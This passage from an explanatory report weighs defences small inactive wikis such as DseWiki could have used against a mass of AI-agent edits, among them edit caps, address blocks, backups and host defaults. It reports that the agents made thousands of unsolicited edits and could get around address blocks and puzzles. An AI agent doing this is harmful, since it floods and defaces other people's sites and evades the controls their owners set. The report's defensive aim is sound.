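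| Editing only with an account the moderator has approved | Almost no edits | Someone has to answer requests for accounts |
| Daily limit on the edits of all visitors together | About 1,600 edits in place of 17,000, at 50 a day | One spammer can use up the day's limit |
| Block on data-centre addresses | Up to 98.5% fewer edits | Shuts out some people, and agents may find other addresses |
| Puzzle or question before each edit | Uncertain | Capable agents can solve many of them, and some people cannot |

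When a wiki's community has left, the best choice is to close it to edits. The wiki for a Massachusetts chemistry class could have stayed online for former pupils without accepting changes from strangers.

A limit on total edits by all visitors suits a wiki that wants to stay open. DseWiki had received about two edits a year, so a limit of 50 a day would have left plenty of room for normal activity. In the busiest week, it would have held the agents to 350 edits instead of about 13,000.

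Quiet wikis can also email their moderator about every edit. Nobody would read these emails on a busy site, but even one would have been unusual on DseWiki. The moderator could have learned about the agents on 24 May, nine days before noticing them.

Business Today reported that the moderator deleted the pages one by one. If the host had a backup from before 24 May, restoring it would have removed everything the agents had added in one step, and probably no genuine edits would have been lost because the wiki had so few visitors. The moderator would have had to close the wiki first, because otherwise the agents could have started again.

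Many owners of old wikis will never hear of these settings, so wiki hosts are better placed to act. They could close any wiki to strangers after a year without edits and let its owner reopen it with one message. Helmut Leitner hosts DseWiki and five of the other wikis the agents reached, so this default could have protected all six.
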